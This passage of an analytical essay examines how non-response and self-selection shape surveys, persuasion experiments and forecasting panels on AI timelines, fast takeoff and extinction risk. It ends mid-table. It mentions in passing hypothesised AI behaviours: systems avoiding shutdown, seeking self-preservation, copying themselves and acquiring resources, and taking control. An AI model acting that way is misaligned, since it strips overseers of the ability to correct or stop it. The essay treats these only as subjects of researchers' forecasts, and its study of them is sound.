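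Müller and Bostrom had tried to prevent this reaction. They coined a neutral term for advanced AI, kept the questionnaire short, and wrote to the most cited authors asking them to reply "even (or especially)" if they thought the exercise futile or misguided. But they also announced in the letter that the results would appear in Bostrom's forthcoming *Superintelligence*, so anyone who shared Dreyfus's opinion could see what the questions were for and choose not to reply.

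To find out what non-respondents thought, Müller and Bostrom randomly chose 28 of them and pressed them by personal email. Eleven came from the philosophy and theory conference and 17 from the most cited authors, and three replied. The one from the conference expected high-level machine intelligence later than the median for that group but earlier than the mean. The two highly cited authors expected it earlier than both the median and the mean for their group. Müller and Bostrom were cautious about the numbers but concluded that they had found no support for the worry that non-respondents expected a later date.

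Three replies could hardly have confirmed or removed that worry. Even if 70% of all non-respondents expected a later date than their group's median, a random sample of three would include at least two who expected an earlier date about 22% of the time. These three were also not a random sample, because the other 25 stayed silent after a personal appeal. People who answer one more email are probably more like the original respondents than people who never answer. Someone as hostile as Dreyfus would almost certainly be among the 25.

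The comparison also covered only dates. Müller and Bostrom did not report what the three said about takeoff, so we can't tell from this check whether non-respondents thought a fast takeoff was less likely than respondents did.

### What Grace's team knew about people who did not reply

Grace and her colleagues invited everyone who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015 to take a survey, and 352 of the 1,634 authors they contacted (21%) responded. They expected researchers with strong views to be more willing to answer, so they hid the topic, kept answers confidential, limited the survey to about 12 minutes and offered payment. Payment gives people with no interest in AI's future a reason to take part.

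They then collected public information about 406 respondents (more than the 352 in their main results) and a random sample of 399 people who had not responded.

| | Respondents | Non-respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of citations | 2,741 | 4,528 |
| Average years since starting a PhD | 8.6 | 11.1 |
| Women | 5.4% | 10.0% |
| First degree in Asia | 30.5% | 34.3% |
| First degree in Europe | 27.1% | 23.6% |
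| First degree in North America | 25.4% | 22.1% |

Grace and colleagues called the differences small. That is fair for region, but respondents had about 40% fewer citations on average and were more junior and more often male. These three differences were statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce gaps so large.

These mismatches probably did not distort the timelines much. Among respondents, neither citations nor seniority predicted when a person expected high-level machine intelligence, which Grace and colleagues defined as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Region did predict it, with people whose first degree was from Asia expecting it in 30 years and those whose first degree was from North America expecting it in 74. But the sample's regional mix was nearly right, and moving 3.5% of the sample from North America to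 Asia would shift an average forecast by only about a year and a half.

A match on citations, seniority, gender and country does not establish a match in opinion. The check can detect only differences in opinion that correlate with the traits it measures. Interest in the future of AI seems more likely than those traits to affect both a person's opinion and their willingness to answer, and a Google Scholar profile doesn't show it. Of the respondents, 39% said they had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about when high-level machine intelligence would arrive. We don't know the share among people who ignored the invitation.

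For example, suppose there are 1,000 researchers, half of them interested in AI's long-term future, and both halves have identical demographics. If 28% of the interested half and 14% of the other half answer a survey, the overall response rate is 21%, as in 2016. If the interested researchers put the probability of a fast takeoff at 25% on average and the others put it at 10%, the survey average will be 20%, while the true average is 17.5%. Comparing the demographics of respondents and non-respondents will not reveal this bias, because they will match.

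A reader commenting on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) suggested that many researchers who weren't worried about AI might never have opened the 2023 survey, and would have answered differently from those who did. An invitation that doesn't mention risk makes this kind of bias less likely, because it gives unworried researchers no special reason to leave the survey unopened. They might still be more likely to quit once they see the questions.

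Surveying a broader field made little difference to the forecast timelines. In 2017, the computer scientist Toby Walsh put almost the same question to a wide range of AI and robotics experts. Their median dates for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence were 2061 and 2065, compared with 2057 for the machine-learning researchers. This suggests that machine-learning researchers were not unusual among technical experts, but all of these groups may have been selected in similar ways.

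### What respondents said about an intelligence explosion

Grace and colleagues asked about takeoff in several ways. Respondents gave a median probability of 10% that AI would perform vastly better than humans at all tasks within two years of high-level machine intelligence, and the middle half of the answers ran from 1% to 25%. The median probability that global technological progress would dramatically increase was 20% within two years and 80% within 30 years.

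The 10% figure matches Müller and Bostrom's, although the two teams surveyed different people several years apart, so it is less likely that one team's recruitment method produced the result. But the questions differed. High-level machine intelligence in Grace's survey already outperforms people at everything, so takeoff starts from a higher level of capability than in Müller and Bostrom's.

Respondents were more sympathetic to the argument for an intelligence explosion than to the prediction of a two-year takeoff:

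| Chance that the argument is broadly correct | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| 81–100% | 12% |
| 61–80% | 17% |
| 41–60% | 21% |
| 21–40% | 24% |
| 0–20% | 26% |

The median respondent thought the argument about 40% likely to be correct. Someone could consistently believe that and still give only a 10% chance to vast superiority within two years, because the explosion might take longer or leave some tasks out. But a writer describing the field's opinion of "an intelligence explosion" could cite 10%, 20% or 40% from the same survey. These figures differ by as much as 30 points, while non-response changed the average by only 2.5 points in the example of the 1,000 researchers.

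These answers are ten years old, and many researchers have probably changed their minds since. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes an online poll of 103 AI researchers by the news outlet Cybernews in October 2026. About 26% said that AI could already improve itself recursively. Another 21% expected this within two years, and only 3% said it would never happen. But with a sample of 103, the margin of error on the 26% is more than eight points, even if the pollsters picked people at random. The question also concerns whether recursive self-improvement is possible, and someone who thinks it is may still expect it to work slowly.

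### The surveys from 2019 to 2024

The next survey, in 2019, recontacted people who had answered in 2016. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes this as apparently the first time anyone had done so for forecasts of AI progress. Recontacting the same people can show whether they have changed their minds, but it can miss those who lose interest between surveys.

AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) put almost all the 2016 survey's questions to recent authors from the same two conferences, and 738 people responded. In 2023, the team added four more publication venues and received 2,778 responses, a rate of 15%. Wherever Grace and colleagues checked, authors from the original two conferences had very similar opinions to the full sample, which suggests that the larger pool did not by itself change those results much.

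The fourth survey, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, ran in December 2024, and its results came out in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the team emailed 19,874 addresses of people who had published at the six venues in 2023. It received 2,052 responses, a 10% response rate, and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake.

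The response rate had halved since 2016, which leaves more room for bias. Field's 2025 survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, also had a 10% response rate among 1,090 people.

Some researchers were never invited. AI Impacts thinks the 2024 survey probably under-represents staff at the leading AI companies, because those companies publish less and less at the venues used to compile the invitation list. In the interviews by Field, Douglas and Krueger, laboratory staff mostly saw a clearer path to automated AI research than academics did. If that is true more widely, their under-representation lowers the survey's average credence in fast takeoff. Getting more of the invited researchers to reply would not fix this.

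The respondents' median probability of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024, and a quarter of them gave at least 25%. But when asked which pace of AI development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% chose a faster one, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one. A sample dominated by researchers who feared AI would probably have shown more support for slowing down.

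### Wording against non-response

The wording of a question can change the answer by decades. In every survey, some respondents estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans. Others estimated when all occupations would be fully automatable, meaning that people could build machines to do any occupation better and more cheaply than humans. The table gives the year by which respondents gave each event a 50% chance of happening.

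| Survey | Every task | All occupations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Machines that can do every task should be able to do every job, so one would expect the forecast dates for the two to be close. The survey assigned these questions to respondents at random, so selection can't explain the gap between the dates. AI Impacts doesn't know why the gap is so large.

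Forecasts about AI research show the same inconsistency, which matters directly for an intelligence explosion. In 2016, respondents expected machines to surpass people at every task in 45 years. But when Grace and colleagues asked about automating the job of AI researcher, the median was 80 years among people with a European first degree, 109 among those with an Asian one and 124 among those with a North American one. A reader could use the same survey to claim that researchers expect automated AI research within 45 years or in about a century.

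People gave earlier dates when asked in which year an event would reach a given probability than when asked how probable it was by a given year. In 2016, asking for the year shortened the expected wait for high-level machine intelligence by about 29%. Grace guesses that people like to give low probabilities but find it odd to name a year like 3000. Adamczewski explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024) that the final date also depends on how analysts fit curves to individual answers and combine them.

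Grace told Filan that framing effects of this size should reduce confidence in the results quite a lot, but that an average over many wordings might still be useful.

Questions about extinction seem less sensitive to small changes. In 2024, the general version produced an average of 18.3%, while the average over all three versions was 18.2%. A larger change of format can still matter. Portfolio mentions a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in a free-text answer. The two results are compatible, since a person can give extinction a 10% chance and worry more about something else.

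Non-response would have to be extreme to move the dates as much as wording does. Suppose half of all researchers expect high-level machine intelligence in 20 years and the other half in 100, so the average is 60. If the first half are twice as likely to answer, the survey average will be about 47 years, which is 13 years too early. Even if nobody in the second half answered, the error would be 40 years, less than the smallest gap in the table.

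Non-response could matter more for estimates of extinction risk, because opinions vary so much. Among the 1,321 researchers who answered the general question in 2023, the middle 90% of estimates ran from 0% to 70% (Kauk 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*). Suppose half of all researchers would say 30% and half would say 2%, for an average of 16%. If the more worried half were twice as likely to answer, the survey's average would be about 21%. That error of about five points is larger than the rise of about two points in the average between 2023 and 2024.

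Self-selection can probably have a much bigger effect when people know the topic in advance. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that, before a Harvard University event on the subject began, attendees gave extinction or severe disempowerment an average probability of 50.5%. The researchers in Grace's 2023 survey had given 16.2%. Not all of this gap comes from who chose to attend. The audience wasn't made up of AI researchers, the organisers changed the question slightly and offered ranges instead of letting people choose any number, and AI had advanced for more than two years. Still, a survey advertised as a study of AI catastrophe might get a sample closer to the Harvard audience than to Grace's.

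Small changes from one survey to the next are therefore harder to interpret than the large effects of wording. Between 2023 and 2024, the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence moved five years earlier, while the response rate fell from 15% to 10%. In the example with 20 and 100 years, if people who expect AI soon went from being one and a half times as likely to answer to being twice as likely, the average would fall from 52 years to about 47 without anyone changing their mind.

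## What happens when people who would not have engaged are asked to

Even a survey that everyone answered would show only what people think now, and many of them have never worked through the arguments about takeoff. Another test is to pick people without regard to their views and lead them through the same arguments that people in the field have considered. If believers agree mainly because doubters left, as in Trammell's model, the people picked should mostly remain unconvinced. If the arguments teach people something, their views should move towards those of the field.

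In the earlier example of 1,000 researchers, the average credence in fast takeoff was 17%, while the field that studied it averaged 58%. Suppose someone could get all 1,000 to study what the field has studied. If their average stayed at 17%, selection would explain the whole gap of 41 points, and if it rose to 58%, learning would. If it rose to 27%, learning would explain about a quarter:

share of the gap due to learning = (average after study − average before) / (average in the field − average before)

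A short or badly written lesson would make this share look smaller than it is. The formula also counts any change of mind as learning, although people can find a bad argument persuasive.

### The ideal experiment

Researchers would draw names at random from a list of competent people, such as everyone who has recently published in machine learning or the economics of growth. They would pay enough for nearly everyone to accept, and hide the topic until people had agreed to take part. They would then randomly assign each person to read the strongest case for fast takeoff, the strongest case against it, or an unrelated text of the same length. Before reading, after reading, and a year later, everyone would estimate the probability that takeoff will last less than a year. The researchers would also have to follow up with anyone who quit, because losing the people who found the arguments weak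 would recreate the selection effect they were trying to remove.

The group that reads the case against fast takeoff is easy to forget. If a good essay for fast takeoff raises readers' credence in it by ten points and an equally good essay against it lowers that credence by ten, then people's beliefs depend heavily on which essay they happen to read.

The experiment would not have to be large. If opinions vary as much as in the example (a standard deviation of 21 points), about 70 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference. Detecting a five-point difference would take about 280 people per group.

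### Reading a single text

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, ran an experiment in 2016 that included a question about takeoff speed. He asked about three thousand readers of his blog, Slate Star Codex, to read one of five essays, depending on the last digit of their birth date (*AI Persuasion Experiment Results*). Four of the essays were about the risks of AI. The fifth, on whether we live in a simulation, was a placebo. Seventy percent of readers said they finished their essay.

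Average concern about AI rose by 0.5 points on a scale from 1 to 10, and people who had read about AI ended up significantly more concerned than the placebo group. Alexander also asked how likely human-level AI was to become superintelligent within one year, which is close to asking about a fast takeoff. Readers' average rating rose from 4.8 to 5.2. Their average rating for superintelligence within 30 years stayed at 7.3.

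The ratings are not probabilities, so 5.2 does not mean 52%. Alexander gave only overall averages for the takeoff question, without a separate figure for the placebo group, so it is unclear how much of the rise came from the essays. About two-thirds of the essays' effect on concern remained a month later, but he did not report whether the change in the takeoff ratings lasted. According to a reader's comment, 3,627 people took the first survey and 2,347 took the second.

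These readers had also chosen to follow a blog whose author writes about AI risk. Only about 2% had never heard of the debate, and 60% said they knew it at least fairly well, so many of them had already read the early arguments and kept reading. One commenter suspected that some were just being polite to an author they liked. To guard against this, Alexander had asked only half of the readers for their views beforehand. The other half had no earlier answer to raise, and their results were similar. The commenter replied that people may still be more willing to endorse a claim while someone they like is arguing for it.

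Field gave experts a similar task in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*. Most of the people Field emailed had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The 111 who responded rated their agreement with nine statements about AI, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated". Each person then received a randomly assigned passage that took less than five minutes to read, and rated the statements again.

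Three of the passages warned about technology: one by Stuart Russell, one by the computer scientist Bill Joy, and one from *Situational Awareness*, in which the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner describes very rapid progress in the near future. The fourth was a magazine article about AI that did not mention AGI or extinction. After reading, people were slightly more concerned on average, but the change was small enough that it could have been due to chance. None of the nine statements was about takeoff speed.

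Only 87 people got past the reading, about 22 per passage. With groups that small, comparing two passages would usually miss a difference of less than about one point on Field's five-point scale. Comparing each person's answers before and after is more sensitive, but it could still have missed an effect as modest as the one Alexander found. Field's result is therefore weak evidence that experts can't be persuaded.

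The other 24 people left before the last third of the survey. If they were more skeptical than those who stayed, even this short experiment lost doubters. Some of the remaining participants were unimpressed. One complained that the passage extrapolated naively from data points, and another compared its reasoning to old predictions that computers would match the brain once they had enough transistors.

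### Does ignorance cause skepticism?

Experts in Field's survey who knew less about AI safety also worried less about it. Among those familiar with "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that we can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the others. Those who knew the term "instrumental convergence" (the idea that AIs with very different goals would all seek things like self-preservation) were less likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated. This correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity with the term accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers.

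Field suggests that some skepticism comes from not knowing the research rather than from disagreeing with it. Alexander found a stronger correlation, 0.47, between how much his readers knew about AI risk and how important they thought it was, but he thought that people probably study the subject partly because they already believe it matters.

Field's recruitment could have produced some of the correlation too. About 9% of respondents were AI safety researchers, most of whom Field had invited through a Cambridge fellowship in AI safety. As a hypothetical example, take 100 other experts, of whom 20 know the safety terms and 80 don't, with 45% of each group thinking the risks are overstated. Adding ten safety researchers who all know the terms and take the risks seriously would lower that share to 30% among people who know the terms and leave it at 45% among people who don't, even though learning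 the terms had changed nobody's mind.

Field warns that experts interested in AI safety may have been more likely to answer, and skeptics less likely. Field tries to reduce this problem by reporting the answers of safety researchers, academics and industry staff separately. This keeps the safety researchers' answers from distorting the academics' average, but it can't correct for the academics who ignored the email because the subject didn't interest them.

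*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that, before a talk at Harvard University in March 2026, attendees who already knew the arguments and attendees who didn't gave similar estimates of extinction risk. This gives some reason to doubt that familiarity by itself makes people worry. Everyone there had chosen to attend an event on the subject. If interest leads people both to worry and to read about AI, familiarity should be less strongly associated with worry among people who are all interested.

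### An hour of conversation

The Harvard event also tested whether an hour of argument would change people's views. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke for about 13 minutes, a physicist questioned him for 35, and the audience then asked questions. Among the 89 people who gave estimates both before and after, the average estimate of the risk of extinction or severe disempowerment rose by about six percentage points, to 56.9%.

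Attendees who knew the least about the arguments raised their estimates the most. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about them, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it, for an average rise of 12 points. The average rise was three points among the 32 who had heard a great deal. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it. This is roughly what we would expect if attendees were learning from the arguments, because an argument that someone already knows should not change their mind a second time. But experts may also be more set in their views, and newcomers may feel more pressure to agree with a confident speaker. Soares and his questioner wrote the study themselves and acknowledge this pressure.

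Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, came closer to reaching people who would not have sought out the arguments. In February and March 2022, Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each. According to *Interviews*, the project's website, 92 were randomly selected from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML, another leading machine-learning conference, and five were recommended. The invitation offered payment and asked for views on the future of AI without mentioning safety. Even so, Gates recalled that usually fewer than 5% of those selected from the conferences accepted, and thought that sociable people who had time and wanted to help or earn the money were more likely to do so.

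Gates explained two arguments to the researchers and asked what they thought. The first was that highly intelligent systems will fail to pursue exactly what their designers intended, and the second was that they will have an incentive to avoid being switched off. Of the 95 people who responded to the first argument, 55 said at some point that it was valid. Thirty of those 55 had never heard of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people want. By a rough count, a little over half of the people new to alignment called the argument valid, compared with about 60% of those who had heard of it.

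If drop-out had produced most of the agreement among people familiar with alignment, we would expect a bigger difference. The result suggests that this argument can convince many researchers who meet it for the first time. But the argument is only an early step in the case for worrying about AI, and it does not concern takeoff speed. Gates asked when advanced AI would arrive, but the main questions did not include how quickly it would then improve.

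Gates wrote to the researchers again five or six months later, and 82 of the 86 people contacted replied. *Predicting research interest in AI alignment* reports that 51% said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and that 15% had done something new at work because of it. This suggests more change than Field found, perhaps because an interviewer can respond to each person's objections. But a "lasting effect" could mean a small change, or that someone became more confident the arguments are wrong.

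During the interviews, 24 of the 58 people Gates asked said they had changed their mind about something. That is 41%, but Gates tended not to ask people who seemed unlikely to say yes. If none of the other 39 interviewees had changed their minds, the share would be 25%. Neither a person's timelines nor their reaction to the arguments during the interview predicted whether they later reported a lasting effect. People new to the subject may have been more likely to report one, though Gates found it hard to tell.

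### Months of argument between opposing sides

A single essay or conversation may be too little to change a considered opinion. The Forecasting Research Institute gave people far more time in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes how 169 superforecasters and experts spent four months forecasting threats to humanity, in four stages of deliberation. The tournament rewarded both accuracy and explanations that improved other people's forecasts. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* notes that the superforecasters and experts were supposed to converge but didn't.

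By the end of the tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Neither group had persuaded the other much. A difference in near-term accuracy doesn't easily explain the gap, since the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate overall on questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

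Some readers thought the tournament had been a poor test. Alexander argued that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI extinction before, and that even a clever person might not absorb them in a couple of months while also discussing a dozen other questions. One participant admitted being unprepared to explain why recent AI progress deserved more attention, because they had half forgotten that intelligent people thought it was mostly hype.

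The institute therefore tried again with fewer people and a single subject. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes how 22 people argued about AI for eight weeks in April and May 2023. The 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew AI well, and the organisers expected them to put the risk above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that supports AI safety work and funded the project, recommended many of them.

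Participants were paid by the hour for up to ten hours a week. They discussed the question on a forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with someone from the other side, in which they had to summarise that person's views. The skeptics also read a series of essays by Karnofsky on why this could be the most important century in history, and most attended three sessions with experts on AI risk. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant.

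The table shows their probabilities that AI would cause human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation by 2100.

| Group | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The concerned group's median was 250 times as high as the skeptics' at the start and about 170 times as high at the end. The skeptics' median rose slightly while their mean fell, so they showed no clear shift. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six said they did so because governments and the public were taking AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4. Only one cited an argument about evidence, which was about how often other species had died out after humans appeared. Another had moved some probability from extinction to an AI takeover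 that people survive, and the sixth gave no reason.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap. In a final survey, each side's list of the other's best arguments was similar to the other side's own list. The skeptics knew that worried people expect AIs with many different goals to seek power, and the worried people knew that skeptics think killing everyone is hard and would require many things to go wrong. The explanation some advocates give, that skeptics haven't heard the later arguments, therefore doesn't apply to these 11 skeptics.

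The organisers chose participants because they disagreed. The skeptics had already spent months in a tournament that rewarded persuasion and had still put the risk below 1%. Anyone persuaded there to raise their estimate to 5% would not have qualified as a skeptic. The project is therefore a good test of whether informed opponents can persuade each other, but a poor guide to what a randomly chosen researcher would think after 80 hours of study.

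The main question was about catastrophe, but the groups also disagreed about speed. Both gave high median probabilities, 90% among skeptics and 88% among the concerned, that AI able to beat people in over 95% of economically relevant kinds of thinking would exist by 2100. But when Rosenberg and colleagues asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the median answer was 2045 among the concerned and 2450 among skeptics. Skeptics apparently expected centuries to pass between very capable AI and AI that runs the world. Some pointed out that AI would also need physical abilities, and that a long tail of tasks would still require people.

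This is not quite a measure of takeoff speed, because AI could become far more capable than humans long before it took control. But Rosenberg and colleagues report that a key source of disagreement was how long it would take AI to far surpass people in every relevant area. Skeptics tended to start by assuming that the world changes slowly. The concerned participants started from what happened to other large animals when humans arrived, and gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps. The two groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The skeptics' median probability of some very bad outcome from AI, such as extinction or the loss of half the population, was 30%, and the concerned group's was 40%.

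Participants also looked for questions that could be answered before 2030 and would bring their views closer together. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. By participants' own estimates, knowing the answer would close only about 5% of the gap between a typical skeptic and a typical concerned participant. Skeptics said they would respond more to real demonstrations of dangerous abilities than to theory. If so, further discussion of the same arguments was unlikely to change their views much.

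### Paying critics

Funders have also offered to pay people to criticise their views. In September 2022 the FTX Future Fund, a foundation financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered prizes of up to $1.5 million for arguments that would substantially change its estimates of when AGI would arrive and how likely it was to cause a catastrophe. FTX collapsed in November, before the deadline for entries, so it is unknown whether any entry would have changed the fund's estimates.

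Open Philanthropy ran a similar competition in 2023, the AI Worldviews Contest, and divided $225,000 among six winning entries. Several argued that the danger was lower or AGI further away than many people in the field believed. One of the two top prizes went to the economist Basil Halperin and two co-authors, who argued from interest rates that financial markets did not expect AI to transform the economy soon. The judges said they did not endorse every argument in the winning essays, and the announcement gave no figures for how much their own probability estimates had changed.

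A prize is also a weak incentive for someone with no prior interest. The average award was $37,500, so a skeptic who spent 100 hours on an essay and had a 5% chance of winning that much would earn about $19 an hour on average, compared with the $100 an hour that Karger and colleagues paid their experts. People who already wanted to write about AI had more reason to enter and were more likely to hear about the contest.

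Paying for each review avoids this problem, because reviewers don't have to win to be paid. In 2021, Open Philanthropy commissioned reviews of a draft report by Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher on its staff, who gave about a 5% chance that AI systems seeking power would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. Reviewers included people from the field, such as Garfinkel, Nanda and Soares, and academic philosophers who might never have written on the subject otherwise. Their estimates ranged from far below 1% to more than 70%. They had all studied the same long argument, which suggests that reading the same material does not by itself produce agreement. Carlsmith later raised his estimate to over 10%, so paying for criticism did not make him more skeptical of the risk.

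The two contests and the reviews were about timelines and danger. Critics could discuss takeoff speed where it affected those questions, but no funder asked them for a probability of fast takeoff.

### Why so few people changed their minds

Five minutes of reading may have been too little to change the views of Field's experts much. But too little exposure is a poor explanation for why skeptics who spent a median of 80 hours on the subject did not change their views more. If time were the main obstacle, those skeptics should have shifted further than people who read one essay.

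Stubbornness may explain more, since few people on either side of a debate give up strong views easily. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had worked on joint projects with intellectual opponents whether anyone had changed their beliefs. About 34% said yes, 24% said no, and 41% said it was complicated. Small changes in belief are therefore common when opponents work together, and the two sides of the AI debate may not be unusually closed-minded.

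A rational person should not expect new evidence to move their estimate far in a predictable direction. Someone who gives a catastrophe a 0.1% chance can't also think new evidence is more than 10% likely to raise that estimate above 1%. If it were, their average future estimate would be above 0.1%, and they should raise their estimate now. A group of well-informed skeptics that stays near 0.1% has therefore done what it expected to do, whether or not 0.1% is correct.

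Newcomers' reactions can help distinguish selection from stubbornness, because people with no settled opinion have little to be stubborn about. If they also remain unmoved, the arguments probably appeal only to people already inclined to accept them. The newcomers at Harvard raised their estimates of the danger, and about half of the researchers who were new to alignment accepted Gates's first argument. Both results are evidence that selection alone doesn't explain concern about AI, even though the Harvard newcomers had volunteered and few of the invited researchers had agreed to an interview.

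For fast takeoff, the only comparable figure is the rise from 4.8 to 5.2 among Alexander's readers in 2016. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have taken people through the arguments about takeoff speed and measured their credence before and after. Three groups of 70 people would be enough for a basic version of the ideal experiment. At $100 an hour for three hours each, payments would total $63,000. Getting most of the invited people to accept would be harder, as Karger and colleagues found.

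## Who joins forecasting panels, and how their forecasts have fared

Anyone can check a prediction once its date has passed, so forecasts offer a way to judge opinions about AI without first working out how selection shaped them. But forecasters also choose to take part, and the main groups recruit in ways that probably bias their views in different directions.

### How people become AI forecasters

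Metaculus is a website where anybody can register and forecast whichever questions interest them. Its "community prediction" combines the forecasts of all its users, as Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* explains. Users who think AI is overrated can forecast elections instead, so those who answer questions about advanced AI probably take it more seriously than other users do. This would tilt the community prediction towards early dates, and perhaps towards fast takeoff. Prize money is unlikely to attract many people who aren't already interested. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, hundreds of entrants competed in the site's summer 2026 tournament, and the humans among them shared a prize of $5,000. Specialists too busy to forecast as a hobby are also missing, and it is hard to say which way they would move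 the community prediction.

Most superforecasters earned the title by finishing in the top 2% in some year of a geopolitical forecasting tournament run by an American intelligence research agency, and the others by doing well on a public forecasting site. The Hindustan Times cites a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, which found that superforecasters could tell which events would happen 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could at 60 days. That is a real skill, but 300 days is short compared with the decades that many AI questions cover. Assuming that things will go on much as before usually works for forecasting a few months of politics, and someone with that habit will lean towards slow takeoff. People who are good at spotting rare breaks with the past have little chance to show it in such tournaments.

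The Forecasting Research Institute recruits experts for its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) by field. It invites highly cited computer scientists, economists who study technology, staff of AI companies and researchers at policy institutions, and pays them $2,000 for a full year of monthly surveys. This brings in people who would not have joined Metaculus. But *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that only about 11% of the policy researchers on the institute's lists joined, along with 8.5% of the computer scientists and economists and 3.5% of the industry staff.

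Two differences between the people invited and those who answered could affect opinions about takeoff. People with ties to effective altruism made up 14% of those invited and 28% of those who answered, so they were roughly 2.4 times as likely as others to take part. The institute defined this group broadly, including anyone whose work focuses on AI safety. The share of staff from the top AI laboratories fell from 18% to 8%, which makes them about 40% as likely as everyone else to take part. If both groups lean towards fast takeoff, the effects of these differences partly cancel. When the institute gave effective altruists less weight, its overall results hardly changed.

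Some people may have declined to join because of who funded the panel. Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $1,071,000 for it from its programme on risks from advanced AI, and a skeptic who shared Dreyfus's opinion of Bostrom's questionnaire could have declined for a similar reason. Others dropped out, and 23% fewer experts completed the second survey than the first. Superforecasters were much more willing to take part, with 60 of the 67 invited by the institute doing so. Non-response therefore hardly matters for that group, which was mostly selected years earlier, when its members decided to enter a forecasting tournament.

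The AI Futures Project is a group of professional AI forecasters, including Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI. In April 2025 the group published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI learns to program itself without human help by 2027 and superintelligence soon follows. As in AI safety, people who expect nothing dramatic for decades have little reason to join, so this group probably leans most strongly towards expecting fast takeoff.

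### Why scoring helps

LEAP gives accuracy prizes, which it calculates with what statisticians call a proper scoring rule. The best-known example is the Brier score. A forecaster gives an event a probability p, and the penalty is (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it doesn't. For someone who really believes the probability is q, the expected penalty is:

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

The expected penalty is lowest when p equals q, so forecasters do best by stating what they believe. The researchers in the earlier example privately thought 17% but said 58% because their employer rewarded it. Given their private belief, their expected penalty is 0.14 if they say 17% and 0.31 if they say 58%. The prize gives them reason to be honest only if they value it more than their employer's approval.

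A scoring rule lets outsiders compare panelists' accuracy without knowing why they joined, though it does not change who joins. Suppose one panelist joined because she expects rapid progress and another because he thinks AI is mostly hype. She gives each of ten milestones an 80% chance, he gives each 20%, and seven happen. Her average squared error (lower is better) is 0.22 and his is 0.46, while answering 50% every time would give 0.25.

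It is less clear how much more to trust her, because AI milestones are seldom independent. If these ten were, the results would be 256 times as likely under her probabilities as under his. But one new training method could produce all seven successes, and then we would learn little more from the ten questions than from one or two.

Astral Codex Ten points out that scores can only rank forecasters against one another, since even a perfect record is unimpressive if the questions are as easy as whether the sun will rise tomorrow. The ranking is fair only if the forecasters answered the same questions. LEAP puts the same questions to its whole panel. Metaculus users choose theirs, and those who choose easy ones can look better than they are unless the scoring adjusts for difficulty.

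### Most forecasts were too slow

LEAP's fourth survey, at the end of 2025, included a question about LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that the median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one calendar quarter's problems.

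The forecasts were far off, but they were tested on a small set of problems. According to a reader's comment on the institute's post, the set had 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. Earlier models had solved one each and three between them, so GPT-5.2 added only two that no other model had solved. The institute also warned that scores on later sets may be lower. However, its earlier research had found that both experts and superforecasters also expected too little progress on three other benchmarks.

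In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026), a LEAP panelist, compared a wider range of forecasts with 18 months of results. The table combines his figures with the institute's.

| What they forecast | Forecast | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
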